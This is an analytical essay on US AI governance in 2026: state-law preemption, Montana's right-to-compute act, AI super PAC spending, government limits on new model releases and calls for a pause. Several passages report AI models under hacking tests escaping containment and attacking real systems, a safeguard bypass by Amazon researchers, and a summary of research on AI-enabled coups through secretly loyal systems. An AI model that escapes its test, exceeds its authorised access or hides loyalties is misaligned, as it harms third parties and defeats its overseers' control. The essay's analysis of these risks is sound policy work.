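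A president can sue states but can't cancel their laws by decree. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, raised this objection to each step that followed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework would let states prosecute crimes committed with AI and decide where companies may build data centres, but would override much of their other AI regulation. Marar praised the framework for largely adopting permissionless innovation, but said it gave few details.

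On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado's 2024 act required risk assessments for AI used in areas such as jobs and housing, and both the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had sued over it. The governor had already signed a replacement in May, before any court ruled, that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Vivek (2026) records in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* that Colorado had also convened several task forces to reconsider the act.

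In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have led the main bipartisan effort to preempt state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their first draft in June. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for disclosing risks, hiring outside auditors and reporting incidents. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. But California would need to act in those three restricted areas if it wanted to strengthen SB 53 after the attack on Hugging Face.

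Trahan called for "floor preemption" when explaining the bill in November. This lets a state be stricter than the federal law but not weaker. The table uses invented deadlines for reporting an incident. State A requires a report within one day, State B requires one within 15 days, and State C has no rule. Where there is a federal rule, its deadline is three days.

| | State A | State B | State C |
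|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal rule | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| One uniform federal rule | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Federal floor | 1 day | 3 days | 3 days |

A floor would protect people in State C, which now has no rule. But it would give libertarian groups little of what they wanted, because a company would still have to check the law in every state. Lawyers would also argue over which of two rules is more protective.

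As of December 2026, Congress has not preempted state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act is pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Lobbying on the issue has come with a great deal of campaign money.

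### Montana's act, clause by clause

The right to compute has a more direct link to crypto. Montana passed a "right to mine" law for cryptocurrency in 2023, and the Pluribus News article *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* describes the state's right-to-compute act as building on that law. State senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the act, and the governor signed it on 16 April 2025.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) finds that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use computational resources. It defines these resources to include almost anything that handles information, including hardware, algorithms, networks and cryptography. The appeal to free expression recalls the 1990s argument that code is speech, but the act protects the use of a computer whether or not that use expresses anything.

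Its central clause applies to restrictions on the private ownership or use of these resources "for lawful purposes". Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The government therefore has to show that:

- its aim is of the highest order in protecting the public
- the restriction is actually needed to achieve that aim
- no less restrictive measure would do.

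Montana's test resembles strict scrutiny, which American courts apply when a government restricts speech because of its content. Most such restrictions fail. An ordinary business regulation usually needs only a rational purpose, so Montana has in effect moved restrictions on computing from the easiest test to the hardest.

The act lists four aims that count as compelling: making sure AI-run critical infrastructure has a risk policy, stopping fraud and deception, protecting people from someone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centres. The list isn't complete, so a court could add the prevention of mass casualties. Applied to some invented rules, the test might work like this:

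| Rule | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A county limits noise from data centres at night | Survives, because noise is a classic nuisance and the computers can keep running |
| A city bans all data centres | Doubtful, if limits on noise and water use would be enough |
| A state agency requires a licence to train very large models | Fails unless the agency can demonstrate the danger and show that tests or reports wouldn't be enough |

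The licence is the important case for AI risk. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, written for a similar bill, praises this approach for moving the burden of proof from citizens to government and keeping officials focused on "tangible, evidence-based threats". This is a sensible way to stop officials from acting on vague fears. But a catastrophe that would happen only once has no past examples, so the people who most fear misalignment would find the burden hardest to meet.

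A legislature might weaken the right by making some use of AI illegal and then arguing that it is no longer a "lawful purpose". The central clause also describes restrictions "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights", and a court could require a company to prove that infringement before applying the strict test. The act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or make exceptions. It binds agencies, counties and cities much more firmly than it binds the legislature that passed it, and it does not change federal law.

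### What it demands of AI that runs critical infrastructure

An earlier version of the Montana Legislature's bill included more protection against AI failures. It required anyone who let AI control critical infrastructure to be able to switch off that control and return it to humans within a reasonable time, and to review and test a risk policy every year.

Legislators removed the shutdown duty and the yearly review. Under the final act, the operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan written under federal rules also counts. The operator doesn't have to write the policy until "after deploying the system", and the act sets no deadline. It doesn't require the operator to show the policy to anyone, and it sets no penalty for failing to write one.

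The duty covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term the act never defines. It exempts cybersecurity software and most chatbots. A power company could let AI run part of its grid, write a policy some months later and comply with the act without any way to turn the AI off. SB 1047's shutdown rule applied to developers, and Montana could have put a similar duty on operators without limiting what anyone does with a computer at home.

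### Other states and the first lawsuit

In August 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, adopted one nearly identical to Montana's act. The model bill has led to few laws so far. In New Hampshire a bill reached the Senate but ended in "interim study", according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Legislators there also considered a constitutional amendment. Unlike Montana's act, it would have bound future legislatures. An Ohio House committee approved a bill in June 2026, but the Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 392* shows no vote by the full chamber. Idaho's bill died in committee. Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025 that protects computing at home and was aimed at cryptocurrency miners, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

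Critics quoted in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* warned that such laws would mainly help large corporations build data centres. Montana's experience gives them some support. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) reports local officials' complaints that the act makes it harder for the public to regulate unpopular projects. The act has also repeated the moratorium's conflict on a smaller scale, with a state government now overruling its towns in the name of individual freedom.

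No court appears to have applied a right-to-compute law yet. Missoula's city council tightened its zoning rules for data centres in October 2026, and a local company, CubCloud AI, sued the following month. The company argues that the city has banned data centres in violation of the act (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). Missoula can cite the act's clause on nuisances. A judge may then have to decide whether the city needed to exclude data centres to prevent nuisances, or could have limited noise and other disturbances instead.

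## Election spending from crypto to AI

In August 2025, a group of technology investors and executives founded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, to help elect members of Congress who wanted to override state AI laws. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The founders modeled the network on Fairshake, the super PAC that the crypto industry had used in 2024.

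### How Fairshake worked

Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* reported that Fairshake had raised $202.9 million by August 2024, including $107.9 million directly from companies, mostly the exchange Coinbase and the payments firm Ripple. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $44 million.

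Fairshake helped friendly candidates in both parties and attacked unfriendly ones. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) lists Fairshake's spending against three candidates who lost: $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Senate candidate Katie Porter of California, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York.

The advertisements rarely mentioned crypto. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from drug and oil companies. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) quotes a former Coinbase employee as saying the aim was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive—reelection". Few voters cared about crypto, so an attack on a candidate's honesty was likely to sway more of them, and other politicians would still know who had paid for it and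 why.

Fairshake claimed credit for Brown's defeat, but he was a Democrat in a state that Trump carried by 11 points, so he might have lost anyway. Congress's actions after the election are stronger evidence of Fairshake's influence. In 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital currencies whose value is tied to ordinary money, and made progress on a broader bill that Coinbase and Ripple wanted. But the election had also brought in a president who favoured crypto, which may partly explain both results.

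### What Leading the Future copied

Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, was Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. The other, Zac Moffatt, runs a Republican consulting firm (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws*). Chris Lehane, who had directed much of Coinbase's political work before moving to OpenAI, took part in early conversations about the need to shape AI policy.

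The network has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its advertisements sometimes say as little about AI as Fairshake's did about crypto. One promoted Chris Gober, a congressional candidate, as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment in Texas but not AI explicitly (Texas Tribune, 2026). American Mission spent about $372,000 on it, and Gober won his primary.

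By April 2026 the network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee raised $25 million in the first three months of that year, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

### The committees on the other side

A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and has resisted federal efforts to override state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the associated non-profit, Public First Action, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic restricted the gift to educating the public about AI policy, but this restriction has less effect than it seems to, because the gift frees the group's other donations for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* reports that Amodei also gave the network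 $1 million of his own money (Sledge, 2026).

Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. It doesn't disclose its donors, although its head, Brad Carson, says they include employees of OpenAI and Google. Anyone worried about hidden influence over AI policy has reason to object to this lack of disclosure, whatever they think of the group's cause.

By late June, supporters of regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, while Leading the Future and its allies had spent $22 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The two networks are closer on policy than their advertisements suggest. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto said his group wants a consistent national framework. Carson said that overriding state laws would be natural if Washington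 dealt with the problems comprehensively.

### The contest over Alex Bores

The two sides clashed most over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed for changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, including weaker reporting requirements and maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Leading the Future supported the final law but still spent about $8 million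 against Bores. CNBC reports that this was largely because he had pushed for the stricter version. Since the campaign could no longer change the act, it was probably meant as a warning to other legislators.

Groups that favour regulation spent about $19 million to support him. Most of this came from Public First's network, and some from Chris Larsen, Ripple's billionaire co-founder and an investor in Anthropic. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, report that Larsen had pledged $3.5 million.

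Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future had beaten its main target but gained little on policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

It isn't clear that the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 1047, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, and $19 million of pro-Bores advertising must explain some of the rise. Lasher was also the favourite, and had $10 million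 of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. These factors make it impossible to isolate the effect of either side's AI money.

### The November results

Crypto groups spent about $170 million on the 2026 elections, and AI groups spent about $79 million. Fairshake lost its most expensive race. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by both industries, broke that record down by how competitive the races were. She found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Someone who backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin in the other 18 races would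 expect to win 83 of 92, or 90 percent. About half of Fairshake's money went to candidates who lost.

The AI networks mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge calculated that 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats. The table lists some competitive races where AI groups spent money at some stage. Its figures come mostly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

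| Race | AI money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, depending on the count | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans. A group that Larsen funds: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in his primary | Rutinel won |
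| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that the safety groups "won big", but the table supports a more modest claim. Democrats won in a landslide that night, and four of the five results followed the national trend. Marques and Graham, Republicans supported by opposite sides of the AI dispute, both lost. Hashim doesn't think AI decided most people's votes.

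### What the money may have changed

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had won 10 of 11. It is hard to tell how much the spending helped, because both networks often chose likely winners. Primaries in safe districts are a better test of its effect than the November election, since they usually decide who gets the seat, but other causes are hard to exclude there too. For example, Fox News reported that Leading the Future would put $1.5 million behind three Republicans in such districts, two of whom already had Trump's endorsement.

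Counting seats could also understate the effect of this spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Suppose $8 million of attacks lowers one candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent, an expected loss of a tenth of a seat. If the same attacks make 50 other legislators each 10 percentage points less likely to sponsor an AI bill, five fewer will sponsor one on average. This influence is much harder to measure than a lost election because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

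The threat of election spending might have softened New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future named New York among its first four states in August 2025, and Hochul obtained her changes to the bill that December. The timing fits, but AI companies were also lobbying her directly, and matching California's law was a sensible aim in itself. In Congress, the network has so far failed to get what it wants most, a national law overriding state laws. Hashim expects the election to produce stricter rules than the FRONTIER Act, partly because members of Congress now have less reason to fear industry money.

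### Piper's case that AI isn't crypto

Piper argued on 22 June, the day before Bores lost, that Leading the Future had already failed because Fairshake's method depends on voters not paying attention. Politicians lose few votes by giving in to the crypto industry, but if they resist, they may face millions of dollars of advertisements about other issues. AI is different, she wrote, because Americans are beginning to care intensely about it, so attacking a candidate for wanting to regulate AI can advertise a position that many voters like. She called the super PAC "a bet against AI's own importance" by people who were building the technology.

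Several later events fit her argument. The network stayed out of most close races in the autumn. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In October, Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

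But Piper may have overestimated how much attention voters pay to AI policy. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. People can also oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without having a view on safety plans for large models. And crypto's method failed in Ohio in 2026, even though it had more money behind it than in 2024 and crypto was still an obscure subject. A strong year for Democrats is enough to explain that defeat, whether or not the public was interested in the technology, and it may also explain much of Leading the Future's defeat.

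Leading the Future describes its record differently. It presented its early primary victories as a success, and after Bores lost, Vlasto said it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". He also cites the group's support for the final RAISE Act as proof that it doesn't oppose all state laws. That is true, but other legislators are unlikely to find this support encouraging when the group spent $8 million against the act's sponsor.

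### Belief and business interest

Little in Leading the Future's programme is specifically decentralist. Its launch statement was about American leadership, competition with China and freedom to innovate. A single national rulebook would move authority over AI from the states to Washington. A network that mainly wanted to spread power might instead campaign for open-weight models or against the market power of the largest AI companies.

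In 2017 Brockman warned Musk that OpenAI must not let one man become an AGI dictator. He is now president of OpenAI, one of the few companies able to build the strongest AI systems, and he and his wife are among the biggest donors to a campaign for lighter rules on them. He may sincerely believe that lighter rules are better for everyone, but he would also profit from them. There is stronger evidence that Andreessen is acting on belief, because he published the same views in 2023, before this network existed. But his firm's investments would also benefit from lighter rules, and its Little Tech Agenda supports them, so his donations can't show whether belief or profit matters more to him.

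The charge of regulatory capture doesn't explain all the spending either, since it might fit Anthropic's but not Brockman's. Conway, who helped launch Leading the Future, owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Crypto money is also divided, since Ripple helped fund Fairshake while a Ripple co-founder supported Bores.

Fairshake, too, only partly reflected cypherpunk ideals. Coinbase, one of its main donors, holds coins for its customers, which makes it the kind of trusted intermediary that Bitcoin's designers hoped to do without. A decentralist could also object that a handful of very rich people supplied most of Leading the Future's money and so gained much more influence than ordinary voters over who governs AI.

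## The 2026 government restrictions on new models and the calls for a pause

While the super PACs fought over who should write AI laws, federal officials began restricting access to the newest models. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models from all customers, and OpenAI limited its next release to about 20 customers at the administration's request. Decentralists had long warned that governments would take this kind of power. But over the summer, AI models being tested at several companies reached the open internet and attacked real computer systems, the kind of failure safety researchers had warned about. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a pause in AI development.

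### A voluntary framework, then an order

The restrictions grew out of a fear of hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Sacks blamed Amodei for alarming the government. Sacks complained that Amodei "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", but granted that there was some truth in the claim.

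President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. He told the director of the NSA to use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing.

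A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

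The government learned of Amazon's report and sent Anthropic a directive, which arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, whether abroad or in the United States, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

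The table shows who could use each model over the following weeks, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A few security partners | Unreleased |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Some American security and infrastructure organisations | About 20 approved customers |
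| From 1 July | General public | Approved American organisations, with others to follow | Approved customers, until a general release |

For a few days at the end of June, the government allowed some use of Mythos, the version with weaker safeguards, but none of the version with stronger ones. This is easier to understand given that Mythos was going only to organisations that officials had approved.

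Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those other public models present. If they are right, withdrawing Fable took no capability away from attackers. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't rule out that officials knew of something worse.

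Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power to help test them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce.

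OpenAI had meanwhile shown GPT-5.6 to officials before launching it, and the officials asked for a limited release. The company agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks.

### One letter and every user

Fable 5 runs on computers that belong to Anthropic or its cloud partners, so every request passes through a company that has to obey American orders. Officials sent one letter, and a service that Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people stopped that evening. They didn't need to find users or seize equipment. Someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it. Decentralists had been describing this weakness of central services since the 1990s, when the government used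 export controls against encryption, and the shutdown gave them an easily understood example.

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the Google Brain research team, thought both the government and Anthropic had shown how much power they held. He opposed the export controls and didn't believe Anthropic had built anything like a bomb. But he criticised Anthropic for limiting the use of Fable in building rival language models. At first the company secretly weakened Fable's answers to people it detected doing such research. After complaints, it began telling them about the restriction but kept it in place. Ng compared this to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools.

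He expected other countries to invest heavily in alternatives, as China had when the United States restricted its supply of computer chips. Even American allies had now seen that Washington could cut off their access in an afternoon. He thought open-source models would benefit, though he acknowledged that training a leading model is hard.

The June order showed that a company or government can turn off a central service for all its users at once. Downloading a model solves only part of that problem, because the next model is still in somebody else's data centre. Users of a downloaded model will fall behind if developers stop publishing new versions, and a government could apply export controls to publication too.

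Some of the people who warn about centralized AI services also sell alternatives to them. Grayscale, a crypto investment company, offers a trust that invests in the token of Bittensor, a decentralized AI network. FSInsight's *Bittensor* includes a slide on the risks of centralized AI alongside the case for investing. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable gave sellers of such products a selling point, whether or not the products can replace Fable.

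The comparison with encryption also obscures why people might want an off switch. If an AI system were breaking into hospitals, most people would be glad that someone could turn it off. The June order shows that an off switch exists and that officials may use it on thin evidence, but it is little help in judging whether the world would be safer without one.

### A licence with no published rules

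People with very different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system opaque and "almost vibes-based", as PYMNTS reports. Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, in July, objected that political appointees were choosing who could have the newest model, company by company and without any law.

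Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration needed a statute, existing or new, to impose mandatory licensing through the executive order, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without one. The Commerce Department avoided this obstacle by using export controls, and Anthropic complied within hours. After that, OpenAI had good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the export controls an implicit threat to every later developer. It adds that OpenAI waited for the administration's approval, which Axios reported on 8 July, before releasing GPT-5.6 widely.

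The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* predicted that government involvement would become the norm for future releases and cited a report that the White House was hurrying to produce a more systematic process. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

Secrecy matters because approval is so valuable. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that when the government is all that stands between a company and its revenue, officials can extract concessions, which could come to include limits on speech. The left-leaning Center for American Progress gave the example that the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that it has done so, but under a secret process the public would have no way to find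 out.

A company can hold a similar power without government help. Anthropic had already decided by itself who could use Mythos. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argued that the issue was who makes the decision, and that the company's motives shouldn't matter. It offered no easy remedy, since forcing a company to sell to its competitors also has drawbacks.

Several people who worry about misalignment also disliked the new system. Mowshowitz called the staged release of GPT-5.6 a "maximally terrible policy", as *Fables* recounts, and the commentator Andrew Curran warned that it would not slow development at all. The company would keep building and using stronger systems while the public waited, widening the gap between what insiders and outsiders could use. Outside researchers would also find it harder to study the strongest models. On this view, the policy concentrated power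 further and did little about loss of control.

### The failures inside the laboratories

Events over the summer supported that criticism, because the worst failures happened while companies were testing their models, which rules about release don't cover. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test of their hacking skills. *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, compares that attack with failures at Anthropic and Meta.

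In those two cases, the testers had designed a hacking exercise to run without an internet connection but left the models connected by mistake. Anthropic explained that when its model reached real systems on the internet, "it treated them as part of the exercise." Meta and Irregular, a firm that tests AI security, reported the same problem. Londoño attributes these cases to human error. He considers OpenAI's case stronger evidence of loss of control, because the model carried out a more complex attack than its testers had intended and exploited weaknesses they had thought it couldn't reach.

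The distinction is useful, but human error doesn't make the first two cases harmless. Any closed test depends on people setting it up correctly, and people make mistakes. If one wrong network setting can lead a model to target strangers' computers, the developer is relying on a single barrier.

The incidents fit the definition of misalignment fairly well, since the systems pursued their task in ways their developers hadn't intended and would have forbidden. But none of the incidents shows that a model wanted power or meant harm.

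The failures also weaken the case for open release. OpenAI could shut its models down, but if a careless amateur had run the same test with a downloaded model, perhaps no one else would have known where it was running.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, responded by asking for better oversight of what happens inside the companies. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs its work on US law and policy, said voluntary reports had not been enough. She wanted mandatory reporting of incidents, a power to investigate serious ones, more information about how companies use models internally, and a government that is ready to respond. These measures would need a stronger state in some respects, but officials wouldn't have to decide which customers may use a model.

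### Sanders's letter and Cato's reply

Sanders went further in a letter to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, calling for a pause on AI development. He cited the containment failures and a Stanford team's use of AI to create new viruses. Londoño's reply, published on 13 August, is the fullest libertarian answer. Unlike people who call misalignment a fiction, he writes that the potential for loss of control "should be taken seriously, especially at the testing stages", but he thinks the right response is to build better test environments.

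His main argument is that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders. Attackers don't need the best model, he writes, because a well-staffed group can make up for a slightly weaker one with more human work. Defenders therefore need the strongest models to stay ahead. He adds that defenders learned from OpenAI's failure that a kind of attack they had thought impossible was possible.

This is a good argument against a pause that only some developers observe. If American companies stopped and a hostile government's laboratory continued, the attackers would end up with better tools. The argument is weaker against a pause that covers everyone able to train the strongest models. Defenders could spend the pause using their existing systems to find and repair flaws. Whether they would gain or lose would depend on the offence–defence balance at that level of capability. If most repairs take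 months and most attacks take hours, defenders might well prefer the extra time.

Supporters of a pause can also question the plan to learn from each failure. OpenAI's models got out through a flaw nobody knew about. A more capable model will be better at finding such flaws, so the designers of the next environment have to guard against methods they may not be able to think of. Londoño's approach works as long as each failure does limited damage and leaves people able to improve the next test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that condition to fail with superintelligence, because people would not get a second attempt. The summer's incidents show that containment fails, but they can't settle this question because people could recover from all of them.

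Londoño is right that the headline about the viruses was more frightening than the research. The Stanford viruses infect bacteria, and they quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. They might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. But he doesn't consider whether a similar method could produce viruses that infect people, which is what someone worried about Nielsen's doomsday cultist would want to know.

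He also overstates the harm a pause would do. He writes that it would end a surge in young people starting businesses, prevent improvements in public services, and stop advances in farming. But his examples come from existing systems, which people could still use during a pause on developing stronger ones. A pause would delay the medicines and other benefits that later systems would bring. That loss could be very large, and nobody can measure it in advance.

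Lazzarin, of a16z's crypto arm, opposes a pause too. But a decentralist who was angry about the June order need not oppose a general pause for the same reasons, because a pause would do nearly the opposite. The June restrictions let Anthropic and OpenAI go on developing their systems while officials chose who else could use them. A general pause would require the laboratories to stop, while the public kept the models it had. For this reason, Buterin designed his soft pause to stop all owners equally.

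A pause would be hard to enforce. Somebody would have to inspect data centres or control the chip supply, and have the authority to punish a company or country that cheated. Miller's worry about a single secret project applies here too. Supporters answer that training the strongest models takes buildings and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. That is true today but will become less so as methods improve, which is one reason most serious proposals treat a pause as temporary.

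### How safety researchers study concentrated power

Some AI safety advocates worry about concentrated power as well as rogue machines, although the argument over a pause can make it seem that they leave that concern to libertarians. Several safety researchers have worked out in some detail how AI could help a few people take power, because mass surveillance and obedient weapons might be enough for a tyranny, and both could arrive before superintelligence. Others consider concentrated power a secondary problem, because a would-be dictator who built a superintelligence would most likely lose control of it, as anyone else would.

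*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues, as Buterin does, that anyone seizing power has always needed help from many people, who might refuse. It describes three ways advanced AI could remove this protection. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass every inspection and later act for that person. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use those systems' skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design to overpower everyone else.

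Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose remedies for each of these. The last column of the table considers what open release would do instead.

| Route to a coup | Proposed remedy | Effect of releasing the model to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Rules that make AI refuse to help seize power, and legal limits on government use | Little, since the state still decides what its own machines obey |
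| Secret loyalty | Audits, and buying critical systems from several suppliers | Outsiders can examine the model, but may not find a well-hidden loyalty |
| Exclusive access to the strongest systems | Share access among several institutions, with more oversight of AI projects | Ends exclusive access, but also gives the system to attackers |

Their remedies and open release overlap most on exclusive access, since both aim to stop a small group from having abilities that nobody else has. They differ in how many people get those abilities. A legislature, a court, an opposition party and a few independent companies could use the same system to check a president without it being released to thousands of strangers. A decentralist can fairly object that whoever chooses the institutions could leave out their opponents. The Center for American Progress' example of the two party committees illustrates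 the same weakness.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger that could arise without anyone planning it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't run without them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does more of the work, that reason weakens.

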